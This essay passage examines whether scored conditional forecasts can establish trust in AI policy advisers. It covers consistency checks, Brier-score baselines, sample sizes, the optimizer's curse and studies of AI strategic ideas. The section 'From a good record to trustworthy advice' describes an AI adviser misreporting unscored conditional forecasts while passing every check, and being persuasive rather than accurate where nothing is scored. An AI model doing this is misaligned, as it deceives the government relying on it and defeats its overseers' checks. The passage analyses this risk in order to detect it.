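She makes 12 cents whatever happens, which is the difference between 32% and 20%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure contradictions in a similar way, by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against an automatic market maker. They applied ten checks to AI models, some of which they prompted to reason step by step, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions tracked inaccuracy perfectly:

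| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The check on two events worked best on the platform questions and nearly best on the news questions. It is also directly relevant to policy advice because it uses a conditional forecast. The check based on the law of total probability did poorly, although its correlation on the platform questions rose to 0.77 under a different measure of contradiction. A forecaster that always says 50% passes this check and the check on opposites, but fails the check on two events because half of 50% is 25%. This may help explain why the check on two events was more informative.

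Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so some correlation between consistency and accuracy is expected. Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The two-event check correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, which suggests that it measures something more specific than general ability. But the study tested only a few models, all from 2024.

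A system can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search still contradicted itself on related questions. For example, forecasters of this kind may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least five points than by at least one. One of the methods that Yuan and colleagues compared removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

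They got better results by training a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9% and reduced contradictions by more than 80%. Without the reasoning, the accuracy gain was less than 3%. They didn't test conditional probabilities.

Consistency checks are therefore better at finding bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. They would become less useful if developers trained advisers to pass them, because an adviser could learn to make its forecasts consistent without learning anything about the world.

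### A scoring scheme for an AI adviser

Suppose a government wants to build a track record for an AI adviser over many decisions. Before each decision, the adviser would give its recommendation and file a probability for every outcome under every option, along with forecasts of intermediate events such as full disclosure. An independent body would store the file so that nobody could change it later.

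That body could immediately check whether the recommendation followed from the forecasts. In the reporting example, the expected loss was 7.0 if the government required reporting and 8.2 if it left reporting voluntary. An adviser that gave those forecasts but recommended the voluntary option would have to explain why.

Someone other than the adviser should choose the questions. Otherwise the adviser could pick a hundred nearly certain events, give each a 99% probability, and earn an almost perfect score. Supporters and critics of each option could contribute questions, an AI system could help write them, and the scorers could use a random sample.

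The mix of questions also affects the score. *Pitfalls*, by Paleka and colleagues, describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions on events that are 50% likely and 50 on events that are 5% likely. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events scores about 0.10, which looks better. A government worried about disasters should therefore score rare events separately.

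Once the government has chosen an option, the scorers would void the forecasts for the other options and score the remaining ones when their outcomes are known. The adviser could then improve its score by steering the government towards an option whose outcomes are easy to predict. The scheme therefore needs a remedy, such as choosing partly at random when the decisions are small and frequent.

Finally, the scorers need a baseline on the same questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models without web search on Polymarket questions, and the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Giving every question a probability equal to the share that resolved "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models' lead over that baseline was smaller.

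A useful baseline for policy advice would be the adviser's own forecast ignoring the policy. In the reporting example, the chance of an incident was 4% with the law and about 5.5% overall. If taking the policy into account doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, the adviser has shown no knowledge of what the policy changes. Beating the baseline still wouldn't prove that the adviser understood the policy's effects, since it might only have learned to infer other facts from a government's choice.

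### How many forecasts would be enough?

The scorers would subtract the adviser's Brier penalty from the baseline's on each question and average the differences. If the true average difference is δ and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of resolved questions they need is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.1. The scorers then need about 780 resolved questions, which is (2.8 × 10)². If 70% of the conditional questions are void because the government chose another option, the adviser has to answer about 2,600.

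A difference of 0.01 is worth detecting, because the best AI score on ForecastBench improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The standard deviation of 0.1 may be too low, because the confidence intervals that Liptay and colleagues report imply values from about 0.09 to 0.2. Scorers also need more questions if the questions are related. If they come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, scorers need 2.8 times as many questions as they would if the questions were independent.

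| | Resolved questions | Questions asked if 70% are void |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.1 | 780 | 2,600 |
| Standard deviation of 0.2 | 3,100 | 10,500 |
| Standard deviation of 0.1, in related groups of ten | 2,200 | 7,300 |

The forecasts would be affordable. The most accurate system that Liptay and colleagues built cost $1.68 per question, so even 10,500 forecasts would cost less than $18,000. Outcomes are much harder to obtain. One federal law might produce a few dozen, so the scorers would have to combine many decisions by states, agencies and companies. The developer could also replace the model before the results arrive, and one version's record may not apply to the next.

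Forecasts of rare events require even more cases to score. Suppose the adviser is exactly right that the risk of an incident is 4% with the law, and the baseline forecast is 5.45%. The adviser's expected advantage is only 0.0002 Brier points. To detect this advantage, the scorers would need about 5,700 similar cases in which a government had passed such a law, but there are only about 200 countries. The scheme can therefore test an adviser's general skill at conditional forecasting, but not the estimate that matters most to this decision.

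### From a good record to trustworthy advice

Suppose an AI adviser nevertheless compiles an excellent record over thousands of questions. The argument for trusting its strategic advice would go like this:

1. The adviser's forecasts have been accurate on questions that resolved.
2. It is also accurate on long-run questions and on options that nobody takes.
3. Its recommendations follow from its forecasts and the government's goals.
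4. It is as honest where nobody can score it as where somebody can.
5. So the government should trust its strategic advice.

A large, well-designed test can show that the forecasts were accurate. It is much harder to justify assuming the same accuracy on long-run questions, because people's short-run accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Forecasters who are accurate in one field may also be less accurate in another. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one.

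AI forecasters also make mistakes that would matter in policy advice. Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The experts thought most were reasonable forecasts that turned out badly, but they found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In several cases, the agent misjudged leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they said.

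In one case, Nigerian university lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said a total strike would follow. The agent twice gave a probability above 70% that the union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days by the end of the year. A more accurate system gave 30%, partly because negotiators had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended the warning strike and later signed an agreement with the government. An adviser that mistakes a bargaining threat for a commitment might also overestimate the chance that a developer will carry out a threat to leave a country that requires reporting.

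Checking whether the recommendation follows from the forecasts is easier, because anyone can recalculate the expected losses. But this check covers only the listed options and outcomes, and an adviser may influence which ones are listed.

The assumption about honesty is the most worrying, because scoring can't test it directly. The earlier forecaster put a catastrophe at 10% and an indicator at 20%. She would raise the risk of catastrophe to 30% if the indicator happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. An AI adviser with the same beliefs could report 2% and 12% instead. These numbers would pass every consistency check, because they still imply an overall risk of 10% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%). Its forecast for the indicator would be honest and would score well. But it would be advising the government to welcome an event that it believed was a warning of the catastrophe.

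An AI system could learn, without a secret plan, to be accurate where outcomes correct it and persuasive everywhere else. This could happen if its developer trained it on resolved questions to forecast accurately, while human raters judged its long-run advice by how convincing it sounded. A company that sold an AI adviser could also instruct it to favour the company's interests only on questions that would never resolve. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments wouldn't detect either problem, because they score only forecasts whose outcomes become known.

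Scorers can make such behaviour riskier by hiding which questions they will score. This works for a batch of similar short-run decisions, but an AI system can tell from the date that nobody will soon score a question about 2100. The government could also put its unscored questions to several AI systems from different developers. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because the systems may share the same mistakes.

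A bad record is easier to interpret than a good one. If an adviser repeatedly fails to predict whether companies will comply with a rule, the government has little reason to believe its forecasts of the rule's effects over thirty years. If the adviser predicts compliance well, the government has reason to rely on its compliance forecasts, such as the 80% chance of full disclosure in the reporting example. But the recommendation depends much more on the 3.5% risk of an incident after full disclosure, and even a perfect record on compliance would provide almost no evidence about that risk.

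## What do forecasts leave out of strategy?

Requiring reporting could be a poor choice even if scorers could check every number behind the recommendation and found them all correct, including the 3.5% risk of an incident if the law is in force and developers disclose everything. Forecast scores don't measure how well people did the work that came before the forecasts, which was deciding that AI incidents were the problem, thinking of three options and choosing what would count as a loss. They also don't measure how well people will respond when events don't go as expected.

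### The option nobody listed

Imagine that American presidents from both parties have tried for twenty years to get a foreign government to sign an agreement. Forecasters put the chance of a signature within a year at 10%. A new ambassador then tries an approach nobody has used. The agreement needs only the executive's signature, but she visits every member of parliament and tells them the United States will owe them a favor if they publicly support the deal. The government signs within a year.

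The forecasters may not have made a mistake, because 10% could have been right for every approach that anyone had thought of. An adviser with a flawless forecasting record can fail in the same way. Suppose she correctly gives option A a 50% chance of success and option B 45%, and the government takes A. Over many such decisions her calibration is perfect, and nobody with the same information could expect a better score. But option C, which nobody proposed, would have had a 70% chance. Her score doesn't reflect the 20 percentage points lost by leaving out C, which is four times the difference between A and B.

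A partial remedy is to also ask forecasters what would happen if the government did something not on the list. If they put the chance of success above 50%, the government should keep looking, although it still needs a specific plan to carry out. Once the ambassador has described her plan, forecasters can judge it like any other. An organisation can therefore have some people invent options and others judge them.

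*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, makes a similar division, ranking strategic tasks by the causal reasoning they require. The easiest is predicting a trend, followed by estimating the effect of a familiar action, then the effect of an action that is new to the organisation. The hardest is building a new theory of how to reach a future that nobody has seen, as Sam Walton did when he arranged Walmart's stores to solve a supply problem. Conditional forecasts can help with the first three tasks, but in the fourth, somebody has to build the theory before there is anything to forecast.

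### Choosing the problem

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems," which planners can't fully state before they start solving them. One of their examples was street crime. People blame it on too few police, too many guns or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation suggests different solutions. Rittel and Webber also argued that nobody can list every possible solution to such a problem, so someone has to choose which ones to consider.

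The reporting example starts with a problem facing an American government. A foreign government whose citizens use the same models may not care whether the United States keeps its lead in AI. If the foreign government drops that question, the law's expected loss is 2 units lower than the voluntary option's, rather than 1.2.

The choice of period can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the government looked only at 2028, and that a third of the risk of an incident fell in that year but the whole effect on the country's lead showed by the end of it. The expected loss would be 1.33 + 3.0 = 4.33 with the law and 2.0 + 2.2 = 4.2 with the voluntary option. The recommendation would switch to the voluntary option, even though no forecaster had changed her estimates.

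People can also divide up the same problem differently. In Molly's example, one person sees two crises as tests of one thing, "institutional competence", and so finds a question about the second crisis redundant. Someone who judges the government's effectiveness in each crisis separately finds the same question essential.

Operational researchers, who apply analysis to management decisions, have developed "problem structuring methods" for such cases. In Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, for example, people describe the same organisation from several viewpoints before they discuss changing it. They might describe a prison as a system for punishing people, for rehabilitating them or for keeping them away from the public. The descriptions are meant to help people with different views agree on something worth doing, and nobody scores them for accuracy.

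Forecasting can still help if analysts write a separate set of questions for each way of seeing the problem and check whether the same option comes out best in each. If it does, the government doesn't have to settle which view is right. If the best option changes, as with the one-year and three-year periods, the government at least learns that its choice depends on the framing.

It isn't clear that AI advisers improve the framing. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which some people had a language model to help them think about a strategic problem. They considered more aspects of the problem but in less depth, and their foresight didn't improve.

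### Harms that nobody counted

The government in the example counts only incidents and the loss of the country's lead. If reporting also led companies to stop publishing their safety research, or bankrupted small developers, the expected losses would still be 7.0 and 8.2, because the question never included those harms. A similar gap can arise when a question's resolution criteria don't match what people meant.

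The law scores 1.2 units better, so an uncounted harm would reverse the recommendation only if it were worse than a 1.2-point rise in the chance of a serious incident. A minister who values open research can then argue about whether its loss would be that bad. The calculation is less useful for objections that aren't about outcomes. For example, someone who thinks the state has no right to demand a company's internal documents won't agree to weigh that objection against a lower chance of an incident.

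Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the same forecasts can support different choices. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies for reducing a risk:

| Cost | Reduction in risk | When a government would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | It wants the most reduction per dollar |
| $100 million | 2% | It can spend up to $100 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | It wants the largest reduction at any price |

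Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters will mix their values into their estimates. For example, a team that dislikes changing policy may overrate a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system that the government already runs. An organiser can check for this by describing the system as current policy to one team and as a new proposal to another. If the teams care only about saving lives, the description shouldn't affect their recommendation. They accept that such checks won't remove values from the rankings, but the checks can expose some of the values that forecasters present as facts.

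### Plans that respond to events

A strategy usually includes plans for what to do next if something happens, but a simple conditional forecast treats each option as a single choice, so it can make a good first step look bad.

The voluntary option had an expected loss of 8.2. But suppose the government plans to start with it and pass the law in early 2029 if any developer has failed to disclose. There is a 40% chance of full disclosure, in which case the voluntary scheme continues with a 4.5% risk of an incident and a 22% risk of losing the lead. Otherwise the law arrives a year late. Assume that this would leave the risk of an incident at 4.5% and put the risk of losing the lead at 25%. Then the expected loss is

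4.5 + (0.40 × 22% + 0.60 × 25%) × 10 = 6.9

That is slightly better than the 7.0 for passing the law immediately. The 8.2 was a reasonable forecast if the government would never have revisited its decision. But forecasters who gave that figure were also predicting the government's later behaviour, and they had no way to allow for a plan it hadn't announced.

Analysts can fix this by asking for forecasts of whole plans, but the number of plans grows quickly. With three options at each of three reviews, and one yes-or-no indicator resolving between each review and the next, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, plans. The government will follow only one of them, so scorers will void nearly all the forecasts. A better use of forecasters' time is to compare a few plans that people are seriously considering and forecast again at each review.

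Opponents make the problem harder because they adapt too. In the game of Colonel Blotto, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. How well a division does depends on how the other players divide their troops. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament in which people's strategies beat those of language models. The most successful people concentrated troops on five battlefields but kept some on four others. The models' strategies were plausible but less suited to how their opponents actually played. Better forecasts of opponents' play would partly solve this problem.

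### A number without a reason

A forecast of a 4% risk of an incident if the law passes doesn't explain why the law would help. Reporting might work because the agency's staff find dangerous models and intervene, or because companies are more careful when they know they will have to report. If Congress later cut the agency's staff, the first explanation would suggest that the law had lost most of its value, and the second that it still worked. A minister who has only the 4% figure can't tell which explanation is right. This may be one reason why organisations so often ignore accurate forecasts.

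The forecaster could make another forecast for a staff cut. But she can't anticipate every change, and the minister needs a reason she can apply to changes nobody asked about.

Explanations are hard to score because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. Karger and colleagues propose a contest between teams that tests how much each explanation helps other people. Readers forecast an event before and after seeing the explanation, and its author earns the average improvement in their Brier scores:

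average of (p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

Here p is a reader's first forecast, Δ is how much she changes it, and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose three readers start at 40% and move to 60%, 50% and 30%, and the event happens. The improvements are 0.20, 0.11 and −0.13, so the explanation's score is their average, 0.06. A persuasive explanation that moved everyone the wrong way would get a negative score.

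Scoring explanations by how much they improve readers' forecasts is better than asking people which explanation they liked. But it works only for questions that resolve, and it rewards anything that makes readers more accurate. A tip from someone at an agency could score very well without teaching anyone how the agency works. Organisers could test understanding better by asking readers to forecast events in changed circumstances that the explanation doesn't mention.

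### Paying people for new options

Option C would raise the best available forecast from 50% to 70%, so an organisation could pay whoever suggested it for the 20-point increase. This would give new ideas a score and let the organisation pay proposers before the outcome is known. However, it would also end up paying for proposals that forecasters overrate.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will usually do worse than estimated, because options are more likely to rank first when they are overestimated. Suppose three options each have a 50% chance of success, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The highest forecast will be 60% seven times out of eight and 40% otherwise, which averages 57.5%. A government that chooses the option with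 the highest forecast should therefore expect it to do 7.5 points worse than forecast. With ten options, the expected shortfall would be almost 10 points.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation. In the example, if the best option were more than 20 points better than the rest, errors of this size could never put another option first.

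A proposer can exploit the curse by submitting many similar ideas. If A really has a 50% chance, she could offer ten variants that each have a 45% chance. With the same independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get a forecast of 55%. She earns 5 points, and the government replaces A with something 5 points worse. Hanson's proposed reward for futarchy has the same weakness. It is ten times the proposal fee, so a harmful policy is worth proposing if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of fooling traders.

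A standard remedy among statisticians is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler also used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The method moves each estimate towards the average for similar cases, and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose past proposals had a 40% chance of success on average, and half of the variance in their forecasts was error. A 55% forecast should then shrink to 40% + 0.5 × 15%, or 47.5%. That is below A, so the ten variants would earn nothing.

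But the same correction would shrink the estimate for C from 70% to 55% and cut its inventor's payment from 20 points to 5. The correction also assumes that past proposals are a fair guide to the new one. That is reasonable for the tenth variant of a reporting rule but much less so for an idea like the ambassador's, which is the kind the payment is meant to encourage.

The organisation could instead pay for results, using A's 50% forecast as the baseline. A proposer might gain $500 if the government adopts her option and it succeeds, and lose $500 if it fails. She could expect to gain $200 from C and lose $50 from one of the bad variants, so she would have a reason to withhold the variants even when forecasters liked them. However, she would have to risk her own money and perhaps wait years for the result. Someone else would also have to forecast A's chances, because she would earn more by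 making A look worse.

### Prizes for questions and the judgement of experts

Organisers can use the value of information to award prizes for good questions. Karger and colleagues suggest a related measure, the Evidence Ratio, which also favours questions whose answers would bring forecasters closer together. It takes the gap between the average forecast if the answer is "yes" and the average if it is "no", and divides it by the average spread of forecasts after each answer. In their made-up example, forecasters give a 45% chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 if AI is good at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it isn't. If the average spread were 10 points, the ratio would be about 35/10, or 3.5. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because the answer would barely change the growth forecast.

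Both measures have loopholes. A question that nearly repeats the ultimate question will look very informative, so Molly bans questions whose measurement overlaps with it. Molly's scoring also deliberately allows inconsistent forecasts, because thinking about a question may clarify someone's views, but this can reward a question that only confuses people. If a forecaster starts at 10% and then says 13% whether the answer is yes or no, she learns nothing from the answer, yet the question scores 1.4% of the maximum. That score would have tied with the fifth-best indicator in the superforecasters' ratings of AI questions.

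A larger limitation is that the organiser has to choose the ultimate question before anyone can win a prize, so the prize rewards good questions about a problem someone else has framed.

Experts can judge the framing, the options and the reasoning together. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), experts ranked recommendations on Chinese social security without knowing which came from people and which from AI. The researchers set no criteria in advance, so a recommendation could rank first for a reason they hadn't thought of. This is useful, but the ranking still depends on how well experts can predict what will work.

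There is good evidence that they can find this very hard. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers ideas to carry out, chosen at random from ideas by human experts and by an AI system running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on the experiments, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of ten before and after the work:

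| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, and the scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated. A funder that paid for promising proposals would have paid more for the AI ideas and received no better research. The research might have been worse, but with only 43 projects, the final differences between human and AI ideas could be due to chance. The AI model also dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence about experts' foresight than about current AI systems.

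### Who comes up with better options?

AI systems have a clear advantage at producing many workable plans for a defined objective. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI tools and military staff planned responses to simulated combat problems. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools in the second experiment produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would still have to check the plans, because some wouldn't work.

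Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one. But the Air Force picked out the best tools after seeing the results, so part of the gap may be due to the optimiser's curse. Breaking Defense (2026) says only that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. The Air Force also measured whether plans could work, which is a much lower standard than finding an option as good as the ambassador's.

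AI models have more room to choose in business strategy, but they can keep making the same choices. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested models on seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly favored long-term strategies over short-term ones, and standing out from rivals over competing on price, whatever the company's circumstances. Levina (2026) says they almost always picked the same fashionable strategies across thousands of simulations. A government that asked ten models for options might therefore get the same option from all of them.

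The largest comparison of AI and human ideas is about AI research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered the 2026 papers only 18% as well as human papers covered each other. The models often found the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches.

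An idea as original as the ambassador's would also count as a miss on that measure, so Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing their origin. The experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were partly judging whether the ideas would succeed, and Si and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about such judgements. Several of the models were also small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the strongest systems can produce new ideas where someone can check a proof.

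In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested whether models could manage a strategy over time. They had 34 models run a simulated battery company for eight periods, dividing its research budget between an established technology and a new one. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. More powerful models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, put too much into the established business and so scored below the students.

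That verdict depends on the outcome measure. Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, and the later models did well on profit. An owner who wanted to sell the company after eight periods might have preferred those models. The models are also at least about a year old, and none of these experiments tracked the results of real strategies.

AI may be further ahead at judging options than at inventing them. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a study in which AI beat people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. If that result holds more widely, a government could collect options from people and several AI systems, then use AI forecasts to sort them.

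A fair test of whether people or AI propose better strategies would take the same number of options from each, hide who wrote them and see which gets the highest conditional forecast. If AI submitted thousands more options, it would have more chances to come first because a forecast was mistakenly high. Where possible, the test would also try out some options from each side.

### Does scoring part of the work improve the rest?

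Forecasting can be useful without covering all of strategy. Someone who proposes an option has to describe it clearly before others can forecast its effects, and an adviser with a bad theory will keep being surprised. Scoring forecasts can therefore expose weaknesses in the parts of the advice that aren't scored. Karger and colleagues also argue that even forecasts only one to five years ahead would be valuable when so many lives are at stake.

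They illustrate the possible benefit with a 10% risk of human extinction from biological threats. Ordinary expert advice lowers the risk by 2 points. They then guess that better policy estimates, explanations, questions and forecasts would multiply that reduction by 1.2, 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3:

2 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 4.3 points

Karger and colleagues say these figures are guesswork, but multiplying them shows that good forecasts are worth less if the questions are bad. In a footnote, they consider badly chosen questions that make the work 30% less relevant. Replacing 1.1 with 0.7 reduces the total to 2.7 points, which removes more than two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary advice.

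Critics expect people to neglect whatever isn't scored. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. If a worker divides her time between two tasks and her employer can measure only one, paying her more for the measured task can draw her away from the other. A fixed salary may then produce better work overall.

The adviser who compared A and B has this incentive. Suppose her forecasts are typically wrong by 2 points and she has a week left. She could spend it eliminating those errors, which would improve her expected Brier score by 0.0004 without changing the recommendation. Or she could look for C, which is worth 20 points to the government but wouldn't improve her score. The danger is similar to when people start using an indicator as a target, except that here the measure can remain perfectly accurate while the neglected work gets worse.

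Something like this seems to have happened in forecasting research. Karger and colleagues, who want more forecasting, complain that the statisticians and economists who designed forecasting contests preferred clean measures. Accuracy improved, but researchers learned less than they should have about what makes a good question or explanation. Allen and McDonald suspect that the later models did poorly in the battery simulation for a similar reason, since developers have been optimising models for tests in other subjects, but they didn't test that explanation.

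The drift can also affect which decisions organisations hand over to machines. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will take over strategic work first where its performance is "most measurable", rather than where the work needs the deepest reasoning. Organisations will also want goals they can specify, mistakes they can contain and someone to hold responsible. Daily pricing meets those conditions much better than deciding what business to be in. A company could sensibly automate its pricing and still harm itself if its managers began to treat the choice of business as the same kind of decision.

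Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing the discipline that forecasting brings to strategy with the drift toward questions that can be scored, so neither side can show that its effect is larger. The critics' argument is strongest when one adviser does everything and forecast scores determine most of her pay. An organisation can reduce the drift by paying some people a flat fee to frame the problem and search for options, and scoring others on their forecasts. It will still have to read the first group's work to judge its quality.
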